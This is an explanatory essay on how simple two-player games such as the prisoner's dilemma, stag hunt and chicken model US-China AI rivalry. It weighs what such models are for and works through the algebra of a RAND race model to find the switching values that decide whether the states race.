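# Simple Game Models of AI Rivalry: Clarifying Disagreements or Predicting What States Will Do

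## What a simple game contains and the two uses made of it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Chess is the usual example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists elections, wage bargaining, arms races and international negotiations. Strategists began using game theory early in the Cold War, and much of what they passed on to students of international politics consists of a few small models with two players and two choices each. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply the same models to the rivalry between the United States and China, whose governments both want to lead in a technology that many of its own developers consider dangerous.

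The game newspaper readers are most likely to have met is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. In September 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quoted Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, who had described the United States and China as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would make both safer, he argued, but each speeds up for fear of becoming the other's victim. In October, the economist Kaushik Basu used the dilemma in *How to stop the AI apocalypse* to explain why proposals to slow AI development may not work among companies, then extended the worry to the two countries. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* ("nobody brakes alone"), a Brazilian column from November 2026, argues more bluntly that accelerating is the best strategy for AI companies,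 however strongly their executives believe in the risks.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, instead call the same rivalry a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is a stable outcome. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, nearly the opposite of the Exame verdict. Understanding what these writers disagree about requires a few terms.

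### Players, choices and payoffs

A stylized game is a deliberately simplified model of a strategic situation. It has a few players, a few choices, and a payoff for each combination of choices. Here the players are two states, A and B. Each can restrain, which means developing AI at the safer pace, or race, which means accelerating at the expense of safety. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. That leaves four possible outcomes, and the whole game fits in one table, with A's payoff first in each cell:

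| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

The letters follow the traditional notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. T is the temptation payoff, which a state gets by racing while the other holds back. R is the reward when both hold back, P is the punishment when both race, and S is the "sucker" payoff for a state that holds back alone.

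A payoff measures how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, including wealth, security, prestige and the chance of a catastrophe. For the games in this section, only the order of each player's payoffs matters. T can be slightly or enormously better than R, and A's payoffs don't have to be compared with B's. The players don't have to be selfish either. Two governments that each sincerely believe the world would be better off under their own lead can end up in the same trouble as two greedy ones.

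A's best reply to each of B's choices is the option that gives A the higher payoff in that column. A compares R with T if B restrains, and S with P if B races. If the same choice is better in both columns, it is a dominant strategy, and A can choose it without guessing what B will do. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. It can be an outcome that every player dislikes.

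### Temptation, mistrust and brinkmanship

Two comparisons therefore determine how a state behaves in this table. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) calls them "greed" and "fear." Greed is T minus R, what a state gains by racing against a restrained rival, and fear is P minus S, the loss it avoids by racing against a rival that races. The three standard games differ in which of these is positive.

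| Game | Payoffs from best to worst | Greed | Fear | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | positive | positive | both race |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S (T and P may tie) | negative | positive | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | positive | negative | one races and the other restrains |

The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story behind the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In the AI version, racing is the dominant strategy, though both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The obstacle is temptation, and with these payoffs trust would not help. Even if state A knew for certain that state B would hold back, A would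 still race, because its payoff from racing alone (T) is higher than its payoff from mutual restraint (R). Commentators often blur this point. The columnist Andreas Kluth, for example, writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that cooperation would be better for both if they could trust each other.

Mutual restraint may fail even if only one state is tempted to exploit the other. Suppose only A has the full prisoner's-dilemma ranking, while B prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained partner. If B knows A's ranking and expects A to act on it, B expects A to race, so B races too to avoid being the only one to restrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a distinct kind of dilemma, one that depends on what the players know about each other. In the ordinary version, each player only has to know its own payoffs.

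In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more than the hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag after the partner has left goes hungry. Neither hunter wants to abandon a partner who is cooperating. In the AI version, each state restrains itself if it expects the other to and races if it does not, so the obstacle is mistrust. Babic and Wong therefore worry about broken communication, because a state that overestimates the threat from the other side can set off an escalation that neither wanted. They draw the stag hunt label from the economics of shared resources, arguing that one country's use of an AI model need not stop another's. That argument supports the label only if it also shows that a state does better when both restrain themselves than when it races and the other does not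 (R above T).

The classic example of Chicken is in the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. In the AI version, each state most wants to race alone, but mutual racing is the worst outcome, so a state that is sure its rival will race is better off giving way. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will never swerve. Clifton describes the extreme form, in which a driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, and warns that both drivers may do it. Kluth finds Chicken closer to the present situation than the prisoner's dilemma, and borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies with matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the place down, but each can raise the chance of an accident. The obstacle is brinkmanship, since both states end up racing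 when each bets that the other will back down. Mutual racing is not an equilibrium in which they knowingly settle.

### One round or many

So far we have assumed that the states choose only once, which leaves no room for reward or revenge. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and a state can respond in the next round to what its rival did in this one. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period relative to the present one. A government that thinks only about the next few months has a low discount factor, so the threat of retaliation in two years barely affects its choice. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, saw early on that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round works the same way as discounting. He also described a strategy now called "grim", in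 which a player restrains until the other side races once, then races forever. Against a grim opponent, a state must weigh one round of T against all the later rounds of R it would give up. A patient state may therefore restrain even though each single round is a prisoner's dilemma. But mutual racing in every round is also an equilibrium, a difficulty discussed in a later section.

### What follows if, and what will happen

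These terms make it easier to locate the disagreements in the press. Capri says that each side accelerates to avoid falling victim to the other. That describes fear, which is positive in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. He differs from Babic and Wong on the sign of greed, which depends on whether Washington would still prefer to race if it were certain that Beijing was holding back. An assumption of this kind is a crux of the disagreement, meaning that changing it would change the conclusion. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, builds on the same idea, arguing that the variables behind the payoffs determine which of the standard games two states are in, and so how likely they are to cooperate.

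The Exame claim that belief in the risks makes no difference is only partly true. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* explains that a race can continue even when everyone in it sees a high risk of catastrophe, because individually rational choices can lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached. But the payoffs also reflect the risk of catastrophe, so someone who believes that even racing alone carries a grave risk should lower T, the payoff for doing so. Once T falls below R, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A higher shared cost of risk has this effect in a 2025 RAND model, which a later section works through.

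Basu's essay has a similar difficulty. Basu invokes the prisoner's dilemma but advises the United States not to race at full speed even if China refuses an agreement. With prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, a state that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, since P is greater than S. So either Basu is appealing to something other than the American interest, or he thinks racing flat out against a racing rival is worse than holding back, which is the ranking in chicken. Restraint is also never a best reply in a single round with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, so anyone who defends Martin and Kelly's verdict by calling restraint rational must dispute the payoffs or change the rules, for instance by having the states play more than once.

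None of this required a prediction. Compare two sentences about the same game:

- If the payoffs are ordered T, R, P, S from best to worst, unverified restraint fails.
- These two states will race.

The "if" sentence is a conditional claim, and logic is enough to check it. Restraint is unverified when neither state can see what the other is doing in time to respond. In a single round each state then compares T with R and P with S, finds racing better both times, and breaks its promise. No fact about Washington or Beijing could refute that, although a fact might show that the "if" does not apply to them. (Philosophers dispute how a model this unrealistic can teach anybody anything, which is the subject of the next section.)

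In politics, people tend not to separate the two sentences. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on a slowdown agreed with China: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He concludes that the United States should not hand over "the whole ball game". With the right payoffs, it does follow that an unverified agreement fails. But the claim that nobody can verify Chinese compliance is a separate one about inspectors, chips and data centres, and a payoff table contains no evidence for it.

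The sentence "these two states will race" is a forecast. It inherits the conditional's reasoning and needs a good deal more besides.

Prediction requires the payoffs on which the two governments really act. Public statements are a poor guide to these because they suggest conflicting payoffs. CBS News reports Trump declaring that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests a high payoff for racing while the other side holds back (T) and a very low one for holding back while the other side races (S). It also reports Xi Jinping warning of a "loss of control" over the technology, which suggests a low payoff when both race (P), while his government dismisses calls for a slower pace as an American bid for dominance. Clifton, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war, adds that states have private information about their position and incentives to misrepresent it.

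A game model needs the right players. The players in the prisoner's dilemma are countries in Capri's version and companies in Exame's. Treating the United States as a single player is also a simplification. In September 2026, a group of Democratic lawmakers wanted AI safeguards passed before the recess, and the Speaker of the House answered that rushed rules would lose the race to China. Kluth asks what happens to the old metaphors when AI models are players too, with no built-in human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

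The choices and rules must also be right. Real states negotiate for years and monitor each other to some extent, as Clifton points out, and they have more than two options. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom CBS News also cites, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps advancing the technology while reducing the risks for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other does. In game terms, he claims that safety work is a dominant strategy. The table above has no row for a state that does both.

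Prediction also requires a unique outcome, or some further reason to expect one outcome over another. The stag hunt and chicken each have two equilibria, not counting those in which players choose at random. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equilibrium concept gives no obvious prediction when there are several equilibria, unless some process leads all the players to expect the same one. So even if an analyst knew that the AI rivalry was a stag hunt, that alone would not tell them whether the two states will race.

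The players also have to choose as the theory supposes. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium required both to defect in every round, but they did not. Nash objected, correctly, that a hundred linked rounds do not test the one-shot game. But he also doubted that people could reason backwards through so many moves, which counts against using equilibrium to forecast any long rivalry.

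A forecaster also has to say in advance which behaviour would count as racing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Trump said on 20 November 2026, after meeting Xi, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting gives little further detail. Without a prior definition of racing, a forecaster could count the agreement either as a first step towards restraint or as part of a continuing race.

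## What a model is for: the competing answers

In *Economic Models*, Gibbard and Varian (1978) ask how unrealistic models can help people understand the world. They define a model as a story with a specified structure. The structure is a set of exact assumptions, and the story specifies what kinds of things those assumptions concern, such as states, choices and payoffs. If a payoff table calls its players only A and B, nobody can check whether "A prefers T to R" is true. Once somebody specifies that A is the United States and B is China, the table becomes an applied model, and its assumptions can be true, nearly true or badly wrong.

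As explained above, most of the assumptions behind the table are false for Washington and Beijing. Scholars have disagreed for more than seventy years about what a model with false assumptions is good for. The disagreement matters in practice because each answer implies a different test of whether a model has worked.

### Judging a model by its forecasts

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. On the usual reading, a theory should be judged by its predictions, and the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. For example, a formula that assumes a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather, and only the fit of the results can show whether ignoring air is realistic enough. By this standard, a race model that makes states absurdly simple passes if real states do what it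 implies.

Gibbard and Varian agree with Friedman that how realistic a model's assumptions must be depends only on how accurate its conclusions need to be. But economists often want to know what will happen when conditions change, and a model's success under the old conditions justifies confidence only if it succeeded because its assumptions were close enough to the truth. Forecasting AI rivalry is nearly all extrapolation of this kind. No two states have ever finished a race to build machines that could replace most human thinking, so there are no past outcomes against which to test a model's predictions, as Friedman proposed, and forecasters have to defend their assumptions instead.

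The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made the fullest case for forecasting politics with game models, most accessibly in *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009). His models look nothing like a two-by-two table. He asks specialists to list everyone with a stake in a decision, and to estimate what outcome each one wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. A computer then works out how the parties would bargain and where they would settle. Specialists know the facts, he argues, but they are not good at tracing how dozens of interested parties will react to one another, and a program can do that consistently. Success for him means a forecast on record before the event that turns out right. (A later section looks at his record.)

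His method needs three estimates for every party, while a payoff table of four letters needs none, which is a reason to doubt that they serve the same purpose. Gibbard and Varian make a similar distinction within economics. Models that economists fit to measurements can be complicated, because they are meant to match the data closely. A model meant to explain something people have already noticed has to be simple enough to understand, so a complication that improves a forecast can make an explanation worse.

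### Models that distort on purpose

Gibbard and Varian divide simple models into two kinds, though the line between them is blurred. One kind, the approximation, distorts reality as little as possible while staying manageable. Someone who uses an approximation claims that its conclusions are roughly true because its assumptions are. A race model used this way could fail even if both states raced, because they might be responding to pressure from their own companies, for example, and hardly thinking about each other.

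A caricature exaggerates one feature so that its effects become visible. Gibbard and Varian's examples include the economist Michael Spence's model of hiring, in which a college degree adds nothing to a worker's productivity. Spence didn't believe this, but assumed it to isolate another reason employers might pay graduates more, which is that people who finish degrees also tend to do the job well. The prisoner's dilemma similarly exaggerates temptation by leaving out nearly everything else two governments might want from each other.

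A model that serves as a caricature should be robust: its conclusion should still hold when the same feature is modeled with different simplifying assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma fails one such test, because its conclusion that rivals will not cooperate need not hold when patient states play repeatedly.

The philosopher Russell Dancy, commenting on Gibbard and Varian in the same journal issue, thought they had answered a complaint nobody was making. In his view, critics of mainstream economics knew that all models are selective, but objected that its models were poor ones, "not selective but fictional." Dancy's point applies well beyond economics, because a model can be defended as a caricature only if the feature it exaggerates is real.

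Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, found a different gap, between models and the world, and illustrated it with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregated housing. The reader scatters two kinds of coin over a board, then moves any coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind, for instance fewer than a third. Sharply divided neighbourhoods form, although the rule allows much more mixed ones. Schelling has shown only what happens on boards. Adding every assumption as a condition (if people lived on a grid, if they came in two colours, and so on) would guarantee that the claim is true, but Sugden says it would then be a theorem and not an empirical claim. Testing for robustness doesn't close the gap either, since replacing the squares with hexagons only leads from one model to another.

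Applying Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation to Baltimore takes an inductive leap. Sugden thinks it is the same kind of leap as generalizing from Baltimore to Cleveland, and that it becomes more reasonable the more credible the model world is as a place that could exist. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose invented characters should behave as such people would. The assumptions have to fit with one another and with what we know about causes in the real world. A model fails if its author seems to have put the assumptions together to reach a result chosen beforehand. This test is useful for race models. If the two governments can calculate the odds of catastrophe perfectly but never consider talking to each other, the author should explain why.

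The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein asks much less of models. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he wonders whether theorists have any right to give advice. He came to see models as fables, and has recalled that even in his applied work he never thought of a model as a description of the world, a tool for prediction or something one could test. Vukutu's *Economic models as fables* quotes the end of the 2006 essay, where Rubinstein says that a good model can have an enormous influence on the world by "influencing culture", meaning the shared ideas and conventions that affect how people think and behave. By that standard the prisoner's dilemma is very successful, and would be even if no two states had ever been in one. But an influential fable can have a bad moral, which should worry anyone who thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong fable for AI.

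In their 2012 book *A Model Discipline*, the political scientists Kevin Clarke and David Primo compared models to maps instead of fables. Like maps, models have limited accuracy, leave most things out and serve some purposes better than others. *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations*, their short essay on the book, also attacks the habit of testing a model by checking its conclusions. Because the conclusions follow logically from the assumptions, they must be true if the assumptions are, and checking them adds nothing. If the assumptions are false, as they routinely are in international relations, a conclusion may still happen to be true, so checking it reveals nothing about the model. Clarke and Primo therefore argue, as they had earlier in *Modernizing Political Science*, that we should judge a model by its usefulness for a particular purpose and not only by its predictions.

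The argument against testing works only if assumptions are either exactly true or simply false. On Gibbard and Varian's account, they can also be close enough to the truth, and a failed prediction is then evidence that they weren't. The argument does show that a correct prediction only weakly supports a model that everyone knows is wrong in detail. Pepinsky (2012), in *Models Apply Here*, takes the book's main lesson to be that models are objects, not claims, and so have no truth values. That holds for a table about A and B, but once someone labels one of them "China", the table becomes a claim that can be true or false. Benjamin Lauderdale, reviewing the book in *A Model Discipline* (2012), found its larger points compelling but disagreed about what we should demand of theoretical models.

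A comment under Duck of Minerva's *Models Maps and Simplifying Assumptions* (2012) points out a problem with the map comparison. The London tube map is useful only because it gets the lines, the stations and their connections right. On this view, a map must still be accurate, but its use determines where. In a race model, accuracy matters most in the order of the payoffs, since a mistake there can produce a different game.

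### From metaphor to theory

Many writers on international relations use the names of games without building any. Duncan Snidal's *The Game Theory of International Politics* (1985) separates four uses of a game, from the loosest to the most demanding. A metaphor suggests a likeness, as Capri's talk of a prisoner's dilemma does. In an analogy, the writer also examines where the likeness holds and where it fails. Babic and Wong come closer to this, because they draw on the economics of shared resources to explain why they call the rivalry a stag hunt. A model has assumptions precise enough that people can deduce conclusions nobody deliberately put in. A theory also explains how the model's terms correspond to the world. In practice, it must be possible to identify the players and what they want without first looking at what they did.

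Models used as metaphors are the hardest to refute and the least informative. Writers go wrong when they justify a model only as a metaphor but draw conclusions that require a theory. "They are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they will race" makes this mistake, because the prediction depends on payoffs that the writer hasn't established.

In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) describe many models as "theoretical cases" that help with a problem by resembling it, as a past event or an experiment might. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, objects that this account relies heavily on similarity and overlooks the role of idealizations, and suggests treating models as arguments. That approach is more practical for AI rivalry because people can dispute an argument's premises one at a time, whereas almost any rivalry resembles a prisoner's dilemma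 in some respect.

### The sceptics and the replies

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro argued that models of self-interested, calculating actors had produced very little knowledge about politics that was both new and well supported by evidence. Their best-known example is voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who weighs the time and effort of a trip to the polls against its likely effect should stay at home, yet millions vote. Some theorists responded by adding a sense of civic duty to the voter's payoffs, but the model could then fit any level of turnout.

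Anyone modelling AI rivalry can explain away a failed prediction by changing the payoffs. Payoffs count everything a state cares about, so a modeller who predicted racing and then sees restraint can always say that the government cared about its reputation. Modellers can guard against this by writing down the payoffs, and the evidence for them, before the outcome is known.

Defenders of the approach, including Kenneth Shepsle, answered that scholars give up a theory only when they have a better one, and that the critics had none to offer. This is a fair reason to keep working on a theory, but it doesn't help an official who needs a forecast this year, since the lack of a better method doesn't make the existing one accurate. Clarke and Primo would reply that Green and Shapiro apply the wrong test. That reply defends models meant for purposes other than prediction, but not the ones that people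 use to predict.

In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Stephen Walt agreed that formal models make arguments precise and consistent, but he cared more about originality and fit with the evidence. He thought recent formal work on war and security had mostly restated familiar ideas in mathematics and seldom tested them carefully. Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow replied in the same journal that consistency has to come first, because an argument that contradicts itself can support any conclusion, so no evidence can count against it. Robert Powell, also replying to Walt, described modelling as a continuing exchange between informal ideas, formal models and evidence.

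They have a point about consistency. The tension between Basu's prisoner's dilemma and his advice, for example, is easy to miss in prose but obvious once the payoffs are written down. But this doesn't fully answer Walt, because an idea can be consistent without being new.

### Can a model that is never wrong about the world teach anything?

The modest view faces a harder objection. If a modeller claims only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, no fact about China can show that this claim is wrong. But then the claim doesn't seem to contain any information about China, and a policymaker might reasonably ask why she should read it.

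One answer is that a model can correct people's beliefs about what follows from what, which are often wrong. Schelling thought that very simple demonstrations could discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that". His checkerboard model shows that sharp segregation can arise in a city without deliberate policy or strong prejudice. It doesn't show how any American city actually became segregated, but by logic alone it changes what people are entitled to believe about a real one. Someone who inferred strong prejudice from a map of segregation in Detroit now needs other evidence.

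The prisoner's dilemma likewise challenges the idea that two states that both prefer mutual restraint need only trust each other. Anyone defending that idea has to argue that neither state would be tempted to race if its rival held back, a claim that evidence can help test.

So the objection fails, but the answer to it has limits. One correctly derived example can refute a claim that something must happen, however odd the example is. Showing that something usually happens takes much more, because the example's odd details may be producing the result. A two-state game can therefore expose a gap in an argument that racing is inevitable, but it can't establish on its own that racing is likely. The game can also fail because its algebra is wrong or its result depends entirely on an unstated assumption. And if nobody doubted the result in the first place, Walt's complaint still applies.

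Here is what each use would demand of a model of the AI race:

| Use | The model succeeds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | its predictions, on record in advance, come true more often than those of other methods | other methods do as well, or nobody can say what would have counted as a miss |
| Approximation | the states behave roughly as it implies, and for the reasons it gives | they behave that way for other reasons |
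| Caricature | its conclusion survives different distortions of the same feature | the conclusion depends on one way of drawing it |
| Credible world | its two states could exist, given what we know of governments | its assumptions look chosen for the result |
| Fable | it changes how people think about the rivalry | it changes nothing, or teaches a bad moral |
| Check on an argument | it shows that a conclusion does or does not follow, and somebody had thought otherwise | the derivation is wrong, or nobody had doubted the result |

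Authors rarely stick to one of these answers. Sugden considered whether Schelling's model and George Akerlof's model of the used-car market were meant only to explore what follows from their assumptions. He concluded that they weren't, because both authors spend so many pages on real markets and neighbourhoods. Yet neither states a testable hypothesis about the world.

### What RAND says its model is for

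In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are unusually open about aiming to clarify the debate over racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks). They want to represent that debate in a "mathematically neutral" model that policymakers could use to compare strategies, and to distinguish the risks of the technology itself from incentive-driven risks that international coordination might reduce. They also admit that the model leaves out much of the real situation, and list eleven ways later work could change it. For example, the two countries might have different payoffs or see the same risks differently, and private companies or other states might need to be players too.

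The model doesn't fix the size of the prize or of the risk, so hawks and doves can each enter their own estimates. Its structure is less neutral. Both countries bear the same risk cost whether one or both accelerate, so a country never adds to the danger by joining a race that its rival has already begun. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racing rival. Chicken, in which racing is not the best reply to a racing rival, appears only under conditions that the appendix describes as generally unrealistic. In their list of possible changes, Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would be different if a second racer increased the risk.

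Their main result is that both countries race if what a country expects to gain by racing against a restrained rival is greater than the shared cost of the risk. If the cost is greater, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. They call this result "intuitive", which concedes something to Walt, but two people who disagree about racing can use it to see which quantities to argue over.

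The report's opening summary goes further, stating that the model suggests "incentives will continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until someone designs coordination mechanisms that rest on common knowledge of the global risks. This is a forecast about incentives, and the algebra supports only part of it. The word "continue" implies that the prize outweighs the risk for both governments now. The report cites signs of a desire to lead, such as the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, but it doesn't estimate the prize or the risk for either country. The word "until" implies that only a coordination mechanism would change the incentives. In the model, a higher shared estimate of the risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A frightening accident might raise that estimate without any mechanism, although the two countries would still have to trust each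 other enough to act on it.

A later passage is harder to classify. According to it, the United States and China "will prioritize acceleration over risk mitigation" if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. This is a conditional forecast, because it depends on whether two real governments choose as the model's countries do. If both governments shared this judgement and slowed down anyway, the forecast would be wrong, but the theorem would still be true. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that neither government does better in a single round by holding back, provided both rate the gain from racing above the risk and the model's other assumptions hold.

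## Finding the assumption that decides whether states race

Abraham and colleagues need only a few lines of algebra to show that both countries race when the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost of the risk. Anyone can do the same with another small model of the race, and so find the assumption behind its verdict. There are four steps:

1. Write each payoff as a formula, using quantities that mean something outside the model, such as the value of finishing first.
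2. Find a state's best reply to a rival that restrains, and its best reply to a rival that races.
3. Solve for the point where each best reply flips.
4. Find out who disputes the quantity that would have to change, and what evidence they have.

British officials who appraise public spending do something similar when they calculate a switching value, which is how far an estimate would have to move before a project stopped being worth the money. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates one for an imaginary project that costs £2 million to set up. The benefits are worth £3,540,000 and the other costs are £958,000, so the set-up cost could rise to £2,582,000 before the project stopped paying for itself. Two officials who disagree about the set-up cost can still agree on the decision if both their estimates are below that figure.

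The economist Dani Rodrik, quoted in an article from the Cato Institute, calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change a model's conclusion. In the standard model of the minimum wage, for example, employers take the going wage as given, and a higher minimum reduces employment. That conclusion no longer holds if employers can influence wages. Rodrik, in *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), argues that even when the evidence can't settle which model fits, models "allow agreement on what the disagreement is really about." He also accepts that which assumptions are critical depends on the question. In the RAND model, for instance, the size of the risk matters to a state only if its rival is restrained.

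### The RAND game in formulas

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The winner receives A, and the other country receives B, its gain from adopting the winner's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the danger of a hurried AGI.

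Each payoff is then an average over the two ways the contest can end:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Abraham and colleagues use only letters, so I chose these values for illustration: A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 10. A country that races against a restrained rival wins three times out of four, so T = 75 + 5 − 10 = 70. The other payoffs are R = 60, P = 50 and S = 30. Since T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

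To see why, subtract one payoff from another. Against a restrained rival, racing changes a country's payoff by

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first part of this is the gain from racing, g. Racing raises the chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x, and finishing first instead of second is worth A − B, so g is (0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, g is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so racing gains the country 20 and loses it 10.

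Against a rival that races, the difference is

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = g

The cost c drops out because the country bears it either way. If first place is worth more than second and racing makes first place more likely, the country's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

Only the best reply to a restrained rival can change, and it changes where c equals g, which is 20. Racing is dominant when c is below 20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20, the game is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, c = 30 gives T = 50, R = 60, P = 30 and S = 10.

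The other quantities have switching values too. Each row here changes one number in the original example and keeps the rest fixed:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which the prisoner's dilemma ends |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of the risk (c) | 10 | 20 |
| Payoff for finishing second (B) | 20 | 60 |
| Payoff for finishing first (A) | 100 | 60 |
| Restrained country's chance against a racing one (x) | 0.25 | 0.375 |

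Someone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma has to argue that the true values of these quantities together leave g above c, but doesn't have to defend an exact value for any of them.

The algebra is worth redoing even in a published model. The appendix to the RAND report wrongly says that chicken could arise if restraint made a country more likely to win and second place were worth more than first. In that case both factors of g are negative, so their product is positive and racing is still the best reply to racing. (Either change alone would make g negative, and restraint would be dominant.) This model can't produce chicken at all while c is positive, because chicken requires g to be greater than c, so that each country is tempted to race alone, and less than zero, so that neither wants to join a race. The error doesn't affect the main result.

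### When a second racer adds to the danger

RAND's single cost c rules out chicken. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states the same assumption as a condition, arguing that if a total loss is equally likely whatever the second mover does, waiting offers no protection, so the only rational strategy is to race. A reader who doubts the condition has no reason to accept the conclusion.

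Relaxing this assumption takes only one more symbol. Let the shared cost be c1 when one country races and c2 when both do. Then

T − R = g − c1

P − S = g − (c2 − c1)

If its rival is already racing, a country bears c1 even if it stays out. Joining adds only c2 − c1, so racing is the best reply to racing only if g is greater than that difference. In the RAND model, the difference is zero.

Keep A, B and x as before, so that g is still 20. Changing the two costs is enough to produce four different games:

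| c1 | c2 | T | R | P | S | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | both race |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 10 | Stag hunt | both restrain, or both race |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 30 | Chicken | one races and the other restrains |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 10 | Restraint dominant | both restrain |

The prisoner's dilemma and chicken rows have the same prize, the same speed advantage and the same risk from a single racer. Two analysts could agree on all three and still give opposite advice on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. Following Basu's advice to the United States, for example, is in the country's own interest only if a second racer adds more than g to the danger.

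When restraint is a state's dominant strategy, it holds back even without a treaty, trust or inspectors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They calculate how bad a loss of control over AI would have to be for each state to pause if its rival pauses, and how bad it would have to be for the state to pause even if its rival races.

Which row is most plausible depends on how the dangers combine. Suppose either state's racing programme could cause a catastrophe, independently of the other's, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each state. If each programme has a 10% chance of causing one, two racers have a 19% chance, so c1 is 10, c2 is 19 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 25% each, it becomes a stag hunt. At 30% each, the second racer adds 21 to the expected loss, slightly more than g, and restraint is dominant.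 The game is never chicken under these assumptions, because chicken requires the second racer to add more danger than the first. That could happen if each state took less care because the other was close behind, or if two crash programmes made war more likely.

The RAND tables also subtract c from both countries' payoffs when the careful country wins the race. One might object that a careful winner builds the safer kind of AGI, so the danger arises only if a racing country wins. In that case, a lone racer causes an expected loss of 0.75c, and a second racer adds the remaining 0.25c. The prisoner's dilemma then lasts until c reaches about 27 instead of 20, and restraint becomes dominant once c passes 80.

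Readers raised a similar issue in the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher. Its model includes only the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. The teacher agreed that if a losing state's AI could also cause the catastrophe, mutual restraint could be the only equilibrium for a range of high risk levels.

### Turning the letters into disputes about the world

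Much of the case for racing depends on B being low. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", and Hunter Ash, who argues that a state has lost if its rival secretly builds a well-controlled AGI. RAND's model can only partly represent this view because it requires B to be positive. Lowering B from 20 almost to zero raises g only from 20 to about 25. But if losing is as bad as winning is good, so that B is −100, g rises to 50 and the shared risk has to be five times the original 10 to end the dilemma.

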